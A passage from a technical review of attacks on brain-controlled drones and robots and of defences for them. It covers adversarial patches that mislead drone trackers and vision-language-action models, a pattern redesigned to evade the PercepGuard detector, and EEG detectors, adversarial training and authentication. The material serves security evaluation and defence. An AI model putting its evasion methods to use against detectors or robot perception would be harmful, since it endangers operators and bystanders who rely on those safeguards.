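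The claim that users then blame themselves rests largely on interviews that Kögel and colleagues held with nine BCI users. *Consent in flux*, a paper on informed consent, interprets the interviews as showing a general tendency to self-blame and quotes one user as saying, "When there was a wrong command, I got cross with myself". The evidence in the interview study, *What is it like to use a BCI?*, is more mixed. One participant, Wolfgang, first suspected that he had not concentrated hard enough, then added that the measurement might have been poor or the time too short. On another occasion he spoke of errors that had occurred, without calling them his own. Self-blame may also be justified at times. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven headset users studied felt fatigued and four had trouble staying focused.

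The cursor experiment gives some evidence against self-blame. When Evans and colleagues made the cursor move opposite to the decoded command, people said they felt in control in 20 to 34 per cent of attempts, compared with 84 per cent when it moved normally and without delay.

However, people who don't feel in control may still accept the blame. The preprint *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people who gave commands to a computer had no instinctive feeling of control over the results, but under some conditions still judged themselves responsible for those results. The participants who disowned the reversed cursor could therefore have thought either that the machine had failed or that they had failed to control it.

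Users often can't locate the source of an error, and some first suspect their own concentration, but the evidence doesn't show that users generally blame themselves. Nobody appears to have tested how BCI users explain errors during an attack. The cursor results suggest that an operator would quickly sense something was wrong if an attacker reversed every command, but could mistake occasional changes for the decoder's normal errors.

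How an operator explains the error affects what happens next. An operator who blames a lapse of concentration will probably repeat the command through the same decoder while the drone keeps moving. Blaming the equipment may lead them to abort sooner, but they can still miss the attack and only recalibrate the decoder.

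## Attacks on the neural networks that fly drones and run robots

Under shared control, the onboard software that carries out a command such as "follow that person" often uses a neural network to interpret camera images. An attacker who misleads this network can make the drone fly to the wrong place even when the operator thinks the right command and the decoder reads it correctly. The attacker doesn't have to touch the headset, the decoder or the radio links. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a network give a wrong output whenever the camera sees it.

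None of the experiments described here used a BCI, but some of them used real drones in flight.

### From camera image to rotor speed

PULP-Frontnet is a small, publicly available network that lets a miniature drone, the Crazyflie, follow a person. It takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and outputs four numbers:

(x, y, z, φ)

Here x is the distance to the person in metres, y is how far the person is to one side, z is how far the person is above or below the drone, and φ is the person's orientation. The drone's software uses these values to compute a setpoint, the next position the drone should fly to in order to keep the person in the middle of the picture. The flight controller sets the rotor speeds to get there, and the process repeats with the next image.

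A wrong estimate therefore becomes a wrong movement. Suppose a person stands one metre straight ahead, but the network reports someone one metre ahead and one metre to the side. To centre that imaginary person, the drone would have to turn by

arctan(1/1) = 45°

When the drone turns, its next camera image changes, and the network may then find the real person again. To keep the drone moving in the wrong direction, the attacker has to keep the pattern in view while the drone moves.

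### A pattern carried by a second drone

Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed solving this problem by mounting the pattern on another drone. They describe the attacked image as

C′ = place(C, P, T)

where C is the original camera image, P is the pattern, and T sets the pattern's size and position in the picture. If f is the network and p̄ is the position the attacker wants it to report, the attacker looks for the P and T that minimise

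average over many images of ‖p̄ − f(C′)‖

This is the distance between the position the network outputs and the one the attacker wants. Like the attacks on EEG decoders, the method uses gradients, but it adjusts the pattern's position as well as its content. The attacking drone uses the resulting T to determine where to fly relative to its victim.

The team tested this only on recorded images, computing the pattern from nine tenths of a set of 4,028 and testing it on the rest. One pattern worked well for up to four false positions. With more, the results were less reliable, especially for positions that were rare in the network's training data, such as a person far above the drone.

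They also found that starting the computation from a picture of a face helped. The best of three faces gave an average loss of 0.024, compared with 0.053 for random noise. A loss of zero would mean that the network reported exactly the attacker's position. The other two faces gave losses of 0.040 and 0.052, so the advantage is not very certain.

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) reported the flights later the same year in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*. They put a pattern on each side of the attacking drone so that it could switch between the two by turning around. They added 2,116 images from their own laboratory and computed the patterns with full knowledge of the network.

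The Crazyflie runs a version of PULP-Frontnet with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so the team tested whether a pattern computed on the original network would still work on the rounded one. With their preferred method, that pattern had a loss of 0.052 on the rounded network, compared with 0.046 for a pattern computed on the rounded network itself, so an attacker who had only the original version would do almost as well.

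In the flight tests, the attacker wanted the victim to follow a smooth path that swung half a metre to either side. The researchers measured how far the victim was from that path.

| In the flight space with the victim | Mean distance from the attacker's path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A person, no attacker | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| The attacking drone, no person | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Both | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

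The researchers qualify the last row, which looks like the strongest result, by pointing out that the person drew the victim away from the attacker in the second half of that test, and that the person's route happened to bring the victim closer to the attacker's path. They attribute the large errors to drag on the printed pattern, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast.

Without the person's accidental help, the attack reduced the error by only ten centimetres. Even a stationary drone could have done better. If the path swung from side to side like a sine wave, a drone that hovered at its midpoint would have been, on average,

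(2/π) × 0.5 m ≈ 0.32 m

away from it, which is closer than the victim came in any of the three tests. The measurements therefore don't show that the attacker could steer the victim along a chosen path, although Hanfeld and colleagues write of "full control".

They do support the weaker claim that a printed pattern can distract a drone from the person it is supposed to follow. The team reports no flight with a blank or random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from computing the pattern. In the earlier tests on recorded images, even an ordinary picture of a face disturbed the network when well placed.

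### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked consumer drones, many of which can follow a chosen person. The tracking software compares each new picture with one taken when tracking began and draws a box around the person. The drone turns to keep the box centred and flies forward or back to keep it the same size.

The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the software draw too small a box. The drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer. An object's height in a camera picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the false box has only a fraction r of the correct height, the drone will approach until

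d = r · d₀

where d₀ is the distance it was meant to keep. With r at one half, a drone set to follow from 12 metres would stop at 6.

For a collision, r has to keep shrinking as the drone approaches, so the team designed a "progressive" pattern that makes the box shrink further as the camera gets closer and picks up more detail.

They first tested this on a quadcopter they had built, running tracking networks whose workings they knew. For safety, the quadcopter did not fly, and an experimenter carried it forward until the box returned to its original size. With the progressive pattern, it came within half a metre of the umbrella from all seven starting distances on both networks tested. It never came that close with the other patterns.

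All the patterns also scored 100 per cent for bringing the drone within nine metres, the range of a net gun. That result means less, because the starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres, so some were already within range. The drone was also carried by hand, so it couldn't overshoot or be blown off course.

The tests on commercial drones involved real flights, ten with each model, and software the researchers knew little about.

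| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already within range | already within range | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already within range | already within range | 8 of 10 |

Screen recordings from the Mini 4 Pro's controller show the box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella, which is good evidence that the pattern caused the approach. The success rates are imprecise because there were so few flights. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent.

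Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looked rather like a standing person and did not use the progressive design. The patterns that did best against known software seem to have been fitted too closely to it. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its software, but did not do this.

In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro was moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5. At that combined speed, it covers 12 metres in just over two seconds, so an EEG decoder that needs five seconds of signal for each command would be too slow to stop it within that distance.

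Xie and colleagues note that someone could use the umbrella to stop a drone that was stalking them, but the operator loses control of the drone whatever the person's reason.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", into robot movements. With a BCI, an operator could start a long task by selecting one such instruction. Most security research on these models so far concerns tabletop robot arms.

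*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) used image patches to attack OpenVLA, an open model that much of the later work uses. In simulation, the model failed 23.5 per cent of its tasks without a patch and 28.3 per cent with a patch of random noise. The best computed patches made it fail every time. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in just over 43 per cent of 100 trials. Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to rely on the appearance of the few robots in its training data.

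That attack assumed the attacker could compute the patch from complete recordings of the task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 camera frames. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm into sharper turns. A printed patch placed in view of a real arm cut the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials for each figure. The attacker still needed access to the model's internal attention values.

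These trials compared the patch only with no patch. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show why a random patch is a useful comparison. They computed one patch on a model called FastWAM and used it unchanged on four others. Three of the five models, including FastWAM, are world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. In simulation, the researchers placed the patch under an object the robot had to handle or elsewhere on the tabletop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with each figure based on 400 attempts.

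| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Computed patch under the object | Computed patch in the centre of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 78.3 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 | 81.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 | 74.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| π₀ | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 | 50.5 |

About half of the damage to FastWAM came from having any colourful square under the object. For the other four models, the computed pattern caused most of the damage, even though the researchers had used nothing from those models to compute it. Position also mattered a great deal, as the computed patch in the centre of the table harmed FastWAM less than a random patch under the object.

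Moving the patch also let the attacker choose which part of a task failed. In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the patch under the second object, and the robots completed 2.3 per cent of attempts. In about 90 per cent of the failures, the robot had handled the first object correctly. Liu and colleagues report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for that robot.

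*One Patch, Many Policies* also measures how quickly these attacks are improving. In its tests, the five models had average success rates of 26 to 50 per cent under its own patch and 49 to 81 per cent under the patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which was designed to work across different scenes and viewpoints. *One Patch, Many Policies* used its own adaptation of the older method, so the comparison may favour the newer patch.

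*AdvNav* (2026) attacked models that navigate buildings by following written directions, a task closer to flying a route. The attack needed no access to the models' internal workings and succeeded 50 per cent of the time against one model and 66 and 87 per cent of the time against two versions of another. However, it altered the camera images throughout the journey, which is harder to do to a real drone than placing one object in its view.

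Researchers have also misled robots run by language models through the wording of their instructions, as Wang and colleagues note.

### How these attacks differ from attacks on EEG

The patches are based on the same mathematics as the EEG perturbations. An EEG perturbation can change every value in the recording by a small amount, whereas a patch can change pixels by any amount but only in a small part of the picture. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities* tested patches covering 3 to 10 per cent of the picture.

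A patch is visible, but people may not recognise it as an attack. When Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, only 5.9 per cent found their umbrella pattern suspicious.

During the attack, the attacker only has to put the pattern where the camera can see it. The umbrella worked on a drone 12 metres away, and tests on recorded video suggest that it could work from 20 metres or more. Unlike the MIT team's radio attack, a patch does not require the attacker to be near the pilot.

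Preparing the attack usually takes more access. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a version where the attacker submits images and instructions to the robot's model and sees only the movements it predicts. Other versions require the model's weights. These may be easier to get than an EEG decoder's weights, because many drones of one type probably run the same tracking software, while most decoders are calibrated to one person. A pattern that works on one such drone might also work on all the others.

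The most important difference for control integrity is that the patch corrupts the drone's perception without changing the operator's intention. No check on the EEG could reveal the attack, because the brain signal is genuine and the decoder has read it correctly. The log would show a valid "follow" command and a drone that appeared to be carrying it out.

The operator may be in a better position than the software, because anyone watching an unaltered camera picture can see that the drone is approaching an umbrella and should stop, without knowing anything about neural networks. The false aircraft warning in Tallinn misled the pilots themselves, whereas here the operator can still judge the flight and the difficulty is stopping the drone in time.

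### Whether shared control protects the drone

In *Shared control schematic for brain controlled vehicle based on fuzzy logic* (Dong, Zhang and Gao, 2019), a simulated car controlled by simulated brain signals handled better when an automatic controller took over as the vehicle's state required. *Research on fuzzy PID Shared control method of small brain-controlled uav* (2019) applies the same idea to a quadcopter, switching between the brain and the automatic controller according to the state of the flight, but neither design was meant to resist an attacker.

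Shared control should still help against some attacks. Software that overrides a "descend" command when the drone is a metre above the ground will do so whether the command came from noise, a radio transmitter or a backdoor. Random interference with the headset would resemble the ordinary errors that the automatic controller already has to handle.

But the software can only reject commands that are absurd in the circumstances. It can't catch a forged "turn left" in open air or a replayed "land" over a flat field, because both commands are reasonable there and it can't check whether the operator intended them. It also needs accurate information about the surroundings to identify an absurd command. If that information comes from a camera and a neural network, an adversarial patch could hide a danger or make the network detect one that isn't there.

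Whether the second model makes the drone safer depends largely on what it is allowed to do. Suppose an attacker has a probability d of making the decoder output a dangerous command and an independent probability v of deceiving the onboard network. If the network flies the drone, the attacker can succeed through either one, with probability

1 − (1 − d)(1 − v)

If the network can only veto commands, and would catch every dangerous one unless deceived, the attacker has to defeat both, with probability

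d · v

With invented values of 0.2 for d and 0.3 for v, the results are 0.44 and 0.06, compared with 0.2 for a drone under direct control with no onboard network. An attacker could also use the veto to block the operator's genuine commands by making the network detect an obstacle that isn't there.

A "follow" command gives the network control of the drone in this way. The tracking software may then fly the drone for minutes, and a patch can interfere at any point. A patch would not affect a "return" command that relies on satellite positioning. Without satellite signals, the drone may have to estimate its movement from camera images, and Hanfeld and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which patches badly distorted such estimates.

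Some systems divide control continuously instead of switching. *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024) describes a robot whose software estimates where the user wants to go and blends the user's command with its own. In simplified form,

v = c · v_software + (1 − c) · v_user

where v is the robot's velocity and c rises with the software's confidence in its estimate. Just after the start, confidence was low, the user's unreliable commands dominated, and the robot sometimes hit things.

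If a drone's software drew its confidence from a neural network that processes camera images, an attacker could exploit this blending rule. Xie and colleagues computed their pattern to make the tracker produce wrong results with high confidence, because drones tend to ignore uncertain tracking results. Under a blending rule, the same pattern would shift control from the pilot to the software. A pattern that made the network uncertain would shift control toward the pilot and make the drone more vulnerable to the EEG decoder's errors.

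A check on the tracker might not catch this attack. PercepGuard, a program that raises an alarm when a tracked box doesn't move like the object it is supposed to contain, detected 60.7 per cent of Xie and colleagues' attacks on recorded video. After they redesigned the pattern to evade PercepGuard, it detected 2.8 per cent. A safety filter that relies on other sensors, such as a height sensor, would be harder to defeat with a printed pattern.

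Shared control can also make an attack harder for the pilot to recognise. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, warns that users may struggle to understand or trust an assisting system's decisions, especially if it doesn't explain them. A pilot whose drone regularly slows down, swerves or ignores a command for good reasons will get used to this. When an adversarial patch draws the drone off course, the pilot may assume that the software has detected something the camera picture doesn't show.

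## Detecting manipulated brain signals and hardening decoders

A printed patch does not alter the operator's EEG, but a forged or perturbed brain signal may differ from a genuine one in ways that software can detect. Some defences look for those differences and reject suspicious signals. Others train the decoder so that small changes to the signal mislead it less often. Still others ignore the signal's content and check which device sent it and when. Researchers have tested these defences mainly on recorded EEG or in simulation, and none of the tests described here involved a drone.

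The results also depend on what the attacker knew about the defence. PercepGuard caught most of Xie and colleagues' umbrella attacks, but almost none once they redesigned the pattern to evade it. A defence tested only against attackers unaware of it may therefore look much stronger than it is.

### Statistical traces of a perturbation

Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adapted three detectors from image recognition and believe they were the first to try this on EEG. Their uncertainty detector runs the same signal through the decoder many times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measures how much the output varies. Their distance detector measures how far a signal's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. The third, a neighbour detector, uses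 the distances from a signal to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of other signals:

LID = −[(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and rₖ is the distance to the furthest of the k. If the neighbours are about equally far away, the logarithms are close to zero and the result is large. Earlier work had found large results to be typical of attacked images.

One of the two test sets came from the nine people in the universal-perturbation study. Without an attack, three neural networks each classified 44 or 45 per cent of these motor imagery signals correctly, compared with 25 per cent by chance. White-box attacks reduced accuracy to less than half a per cent. One, an optimisation attack, searches for the smallest change that makes the decoder misclassify the signal, and its perturbations were 8 to 19 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign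 method.

The table shows how well the detectors recognised attacks on EEGNet. Each figure is an AUC, the percentage chance that the detector rates a random attacked signal as more suspicious than a random normal one, so random guessing would score 50.

| Attack on motor imagery signals | Uncertainty | Neighbours | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 67 | 92 | 92 |
| Projected gradient descent | 66 | 95 | 97 |
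| Optimisation attack | 56 | 72 | 69 |
| Optimisation attack, detector trained on the fast gradient sign method | 56 | 65 | 69 |
| Black-box attack computed on DeepCNN | 65 | 69 | 54 |

The uncertainty detector achieved the study's best score, 99.9, against projected gradient descent on the other test set, which contained brain responses to good and bad feedback. But on the same recordings, after training on the fast gradient sign method, it scored only 23 to 31 against the optimisation attack, rating attacked signals as less suspicious than normal ones.

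A likely reason is that the first attack pushes a signal so far into the wrong class that the decoder classifies it with very high confidence, while the optimisation attack stops as soon as the classification changes. A detector trained to flag unusually high confidence will then rate clean signals as more suspicious than those altered by the optimisation attack. The other two detectors performed much better, scoring between 79 and 91.

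These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work in use. Chen and Wu tested them only on normal signals that the decoder had read correctly, which excluded more than half of the motor imagery recordings. A detector may well mistake signals that the decoder misreads without any attack for manipulated ones, and an operator produces many such signals.

None of the attackers tried to evade the detector, either. An attacker who knows how the detector works can add its suspicion score to the loss they minimise and search for a perturbation that fools both the decoder and the detector. In image recognition, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017, although Chen and Wu point out that the approach behind their own uncertainty detector was the hardest to evade.

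Sayah Ben Aissa, Kerrache and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial resilience in EEG-based BCI systems*, combine a detector and a decoder in a two-level system. At the first level, a generator network produces artificial attack signals while a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from normal EEG, and the two improve by competing. The discriminator then serves as the detector. Signals that pass it go to the second level, which decodes the command and reuses some of what the first level learned.

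The team reports better detection and decoding than earlier methods on one widely used dataset. Generated attacks give the detector more varied training examples than a fixed set would. But the detector still learns from the kinds of attack the generator produces, and the transfer results above suggest that a different kind could evade detection. A replayed recording would be especially hard to detect because it is normal EEG. In its summary, the team mentions no test against an attacker who knew the discriminator.

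### False alarms in an hour of flying

A detector that seems accurate in a laboratory can be almost useless in flight, because nearly all the signals it examines are genuine. At one command every 2 seconds, an operator gives 1,800 commands an hour. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises

1,800 × 0.01 = 18

false alarms an hour, or one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Suppose an attacker forges two commands during that hour and the detector catches both. The operator sees about 20 alarms, of which two are real. On the great majority of flights nobody attacks at all, and every alarm is false. After a few hours of this, most operators would presumably start to ignore the detector or switch it off, much as the airline-style simulator pilots did with their collision alerts.

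Making the detector less sensitive reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks. An AUC doesn't show how many, but a rough estimate is possible if the suspicion scores of normal and attacked signals follow bell curves of equal width. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, the share of attacks detected is then

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A detector with an AUC of 99 per cent would catch about 83 per cent of attacks. With an AUC of 80 per cent, close to the best that Chen and Wu achieved against the optimisation attack on motor imagery, it would catch only 13 per cent. To get down to one false alarm in ten hours of flying, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.006 per cent, and then even the better detector would catch little more than a quarter of attacks.

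An easier fix is to raise an alarm only after two suspicious signals in a row. If false alarms are independent, two in a row would occur about once every five and a half hours. But a single forged command would never raise an alarm, and under shared control a single "land" may be enough for the attacker. False alarms are also unlikely to be independent, since a loose electrode can make several signals in a row look suspicious.

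Counting wrong commands runs into the same problem. Take a decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time and a rule that raises an alarm after four or more errors in ten commands. If errors are independent, the chance of this happening without an attack is one minus the chances of zero, one, two and three errors:

1 − (0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302 + 0.201) ≈ 0.12

An hour contains 180 groups of ten commands, so the rule would raise about 22 false alarms an hour. Requiring seven errors in ten would reduce that to about one every six hours. However, an attacker who made the decoder wrong half the time would then trigger the alarm in only 17 per cent of groups, and each group takes 20 seconds.

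Counting errors over more commands separates the two cases better. In 100 commands, this decoder makes 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 4. An attack that doubled the error rate to 40 per cent would stand out clearly, but detecting it would take more than three minutes.

Software can't count these errors alone because it has no direct measure of what the operator intended. The operator would have to report each error, or the system would have to infer it from error-related potentials, which it will sometimes misclassify. A tired operator also makes errors in clusters, so a run of bad commands is weaker evidence of an attack than the calculation implies.

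### Training on attacked signals

Adversarial training tries to make the decoder give the right answer even when someone has altered the signal. Each time the training software processes a batch of recordings, it first computes the perturbations that would harm the current decoder most, and then adjusts the decoder's weights so that it reads the perturbed recordings correctly. New weights have new weak points, so it computes fresh perturbations for the next batch. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

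min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

where f is the decoder, x a recording, y the correct command and L the loss. No value of the perturbation δ may be larger than ε. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

The usual cost is lower accuracy on clean signals. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, suspected that differences between people and between sessions were partly to blame, and removed some of those differences before training. For each session, they compute how strongly the electrodes vary together on average, and then transform the recordings so that this average becomes the same for every session:

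R = (1/N) · Σ XₙXₙᵀ and X̃ₙ = R^(−1/2) · Xₙ

Here Xₙ is the n-th of N recordings, with one row per electrode, and X̃ₙ is the aligned version.

They trained EEGNet on one day's recordings of the four-way motor imagery task and tested it on another day's. They attacked it with AutoAttack, which combines four methods and has broken many defences in image recognition. The columns show percentage accuracy under attacks limited to 1, 3 and 5 per cent of the EEG's normal variation.

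| Training | No attack | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8 | 35.6 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial (1%) | 56.0 | 48.3 | 33.7 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary, aligned data | 69.8 | 57.5 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial (1%), aligned data | 73.3 | 66.8 | 51.1 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial (5%), aligned data | 67.5 | 64.7 | 59.2 | 53.0 |

The improvement from 0.9 to 53.0 per cent under the strongest attack is large, and alignment alone accounts for a good part of it. However, the comparison between aligned and unaligned decoders is not quite fair, because the researchers added the perturbations after alignment. Alignment rescales the signals, so 5 per cent of an aligned signal may not be the same physical change as 5 per cent of the original. Among the aligned decoders, light adversarial training raised accuracy both with and without an attack. Heavier training lowered accuracy on clean signals by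 about two points but gave much better protection.

This defence also has the best test against a knowledgeable attacker, because Chen and colleagues computed the attacks on the hardened decoder itself, with full access to its weights. Still, with a decoder that is 53 per cent accurate, nearly half the commands sent to a drone would be wrong.

The method did worse on harder tasks. With six imagined movements, hardening raised DeepCNN's accuracy from 25 to 35 per cent without an attack, but under the strongest attack the hardened decoder scored 8 per cent, half the accuracy of guessing. More training data made the decoders more accurate but still left them vulnerable to attack. Pre-training on other people's recordings, a common way to shorten calibration, raised accuracy on clean signals but lowered it under the larger attacks.

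In the attack tests, the researchers aligned each session using all of its recordings, including later ones that a drone's decoder would not yet have during live control. They measured the accuracy of a version that updates the alignment after every signal, but did not test it under attack. That version would include any attacked signals in its running average, so a strong false signal could distort how the decoder processes the genuine ones that follow.

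The size limit matters even more. Liu and colleagues let their universal perturbation reach about a fifth of the EEG's normal variation, four times the largest change in the table. Meng and colleagues' backdoor pulses had to be at least that large to work reliably, and a radio transmitter can add a rhythm stronger than the brain's own. Adversarial training with small perturbations doesn't guarantee protection against changes this large. It also does nothing against a replayed command, which a good decoder should read correctly.

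### A decoder that scored higher under attack

Some researchers hope that a suitable network design will resist attacks without special training. Chowdhury and Hossain propose a small network that turns each stretch of EEG into a spectrogram, a picture of each frequency's strength over time, and classifies the picture. They report 88.21 per cent accuracy on clean signals and 73.02 per cent after an attack with the fast gradient sign method. EEGNet, DeepConvNet and SleepEEGNet all fell below 7 per cent.

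The paper's headline figure is much higher, an average of 99.97 per cent across three attack strengths. This is better than the network's result with no attack, which is a reason for suspicion. DeepConvNet showed the same pattern, with 47.66 per cent on clean signals, 6.17 per cent after one attack and 99.44 per cent in the weakest of the three graded tests.

Chowdhury and Hossain attribute the high scores to the spectrograms, to uniform training settings and to averaging ten copies of the network. None of these explains why an attack would help. The graded tests may have used networks already trained on attacked pictures, since a caption in the paper refers to a "Robust Model". The fast gradient sign method uses the correct answer to compute its perturbation, so a network that has seen many such perturbations can learn to infer the answer from the perturbation itself. Researchers in image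 recognition call this label leaking. If this happened here, the 99.97 per cent measures how well the network recognises perturbations made by one method, and an attacker who used another method would not reveal the answer in this way. But Chowdhury and Hossain also list adversarial training as future work, so the cause is unclear.

The lower figure, 73.02 per cent, is more believable but has limits. The researchers added the perturbations to the pictures, and an attacker who can only alter the EEG might not be able to produce the same pictures. They describe two attack methods, give results for the weaker one, and leave black-box attacks to later work.

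Chowdhury and Hossain cite an earlier two-level system from Sayah Ben Aissa's group that scored 99.92 per cent on the same nine people's recordings under attack by the fast gradient sign method. In Chen and colleagues' tests, no decoder scored above 75 per cent on those recordings, even without an attack. The 99.92 per cent may therefore describe how well the system separates attacked signals from normal ones, rather than how well it tells four movements apart.

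### What recent benchmarks measure

Such claims would be easier to judge if independent teams tested many decoders in the same way. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test the robustness of EEG models, but most cover accidents and natural variation rather than attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares six foundation models and one conventional network on ten datasets, adding noise and removing electrodes after training. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) also includes a test with missing electrodes. Cong and colleagues describe the behaviour of EEG foundation models under attack as "largely unexplored".

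Tests of accidental signal disturbances are still useful for estimating false alarms. *CodeBrain* (2025) introduces a foundation model and tests it with a slow, steady drift in the signal, which exaggerates the effect of a change in electrode contact. On one set of sleep recordings, the drift lowered three measures of performance by 28 to 38 per cent. A detector that flags unusual decoder behaviour could easily mistake such a drift for an attack.

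In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026) changed the number of electrodes and measured how far the models' internal features shifted and how much accuracy fell. Large shifts in the features did not always reduce accuracy, and accuracy sometimes fell while the features stayed stable. Two of Chen and Wu's detectors rely on this kind of feature, so on a foundation model they might flag harmless changes and miss damaging ones.

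*RobustSeiz* (2026), an open-source framework for testing seizure detectors, includes deliberate attacks as well as noise and changes in recording conditions. It measures perturbations relative to the normalised signal rather than in microvolts, so its results can't show how strong a transmitter an attacker would need. It tests finished models and leaves their training data to the user, so it would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Its developers have not yet published a large comparison of models. Seizure detectors also don't issue commands, so a similar framework for motor imagery and SSVEP decoders would be more useful for drones.

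### Mixing the channels in secret

A receiver can check whether a signal came from the right headset, rather than whether it looks genuine. In *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface against Noise-Based and Fake P300 Cyberattacks*, Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto (2021) first showed that ordinary decoders don't detect fake signals. For each of five men, they replaced 400 of 1,440 recorded brain responses with noisy or artificial ones. They built the artificial responses from other people's recordings and scaled them to pass the usual checks for abnormal voltages. Average accuracy fell by 3 to 7 per cent, and none of the decoders gave any sign of a problem.

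Their defence gives the headset and the computer the same secret starting number for a random-number generator, so that both pick the same four EEG channels in each round. If a and b are the signals on two of those channels, the headset calculates

x = ab/(a + b) and y = ab/(a − b)

and sends x and y on the other two, along with b unchanged. Since

1/x + 1/y = 2/b

the computer can work out b from x and y and compare it with the b it received. With a = 3 and b = 2, for example, x is 1.2 and y is 6, and both sides of the equation equal 1. Forged data will almost never satisfy the equation on the right channels.

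In a simulation of 144 million attacks, the system rejected 99.996 per cent. Only 6,112 got through, which is close to what blind guessing would achieve. A 14-channel headset offers

14 × 13 × 12 × 11 = 24,024

ways to choose four channels in order, and one 24,024th of 144 million is 5,994. The result therefore reflects the number of possible arrangements and has little to do with brain signals. It would apply equally to replayed recordings, because an old recording contains an old arrangement. On a headset with eight channels, an attacker would get through about once in 1,680 attempts.

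The simulated attacker knew the method but not the secret number, which Mezzina and colleagues call the worst case. An attacker who first records a transmission would be worse, because they could try every arrangement on a computer until one satisfies the equation, then use it for as long as it stays in force. The check also passes if an attacker multiplies every channel by the same number, because both sides of the equation change together. Multiplying by minus one would turn the whole recording upside down, which could hide a genuine P300. Each round of the check also ignores most of the channels, so a change to a single channel would often go undetected. The researchers did not test any of these attacks.

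When the check fails, the system treats the signal as containing no P300. This raised accuracy to about 4 per cent above its level without an attack, but only because five out of six signals in a P300 speller contain no P300, so that answer is usually right. The share of real P300s it detected fell by 10.9 per cent. An attacker could therefore no longer choose a drone's command but could still block the operator's.

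### Keys, counters and signed decoders

A standard cryptographic tool does the same job more thoroughly. A message authentication code is a short tag that the headset calculates from the data and a secret key:

tag = MAC(key, counter, data)

The computer uses the same key to recalculate the tag and discards the packet if the two tags differ. Changing any value on any channel changes the tag, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The method is public, so only the key has to be secret. Mezzina and colleagues worry that encryption and attack-detection software can demand too much computing power, whereas their own check added less than a millisecond. But many small wireless devices already use both encryption and authentication, so the extra computing is probably acceptable on a headset.

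The counter lets the computer detect a replay. It goes up by one with every packet, and the computer rejects any packet whose counter is not higher than that of the last packet it accepted. An attacker can't give an old recording a new counter without the key.

However, a counter shows only the order in which the headset sent the packets, so it can't reveal an attack that delays packets without reordering them. The receiver therefore also needs a time limit. For a P300 interface the limit has to be strict, since even a short delay can make the decoder match a brain response to the wrong flash. A strict limit requires closely synchronised clocks in the headset and the computer, and the receiver will discard genuine packets when the radio link is slow. A time limit might partly protect against the desynchronisation attacks in *NERVE Attacks*, at least when the delay occurs on the link.

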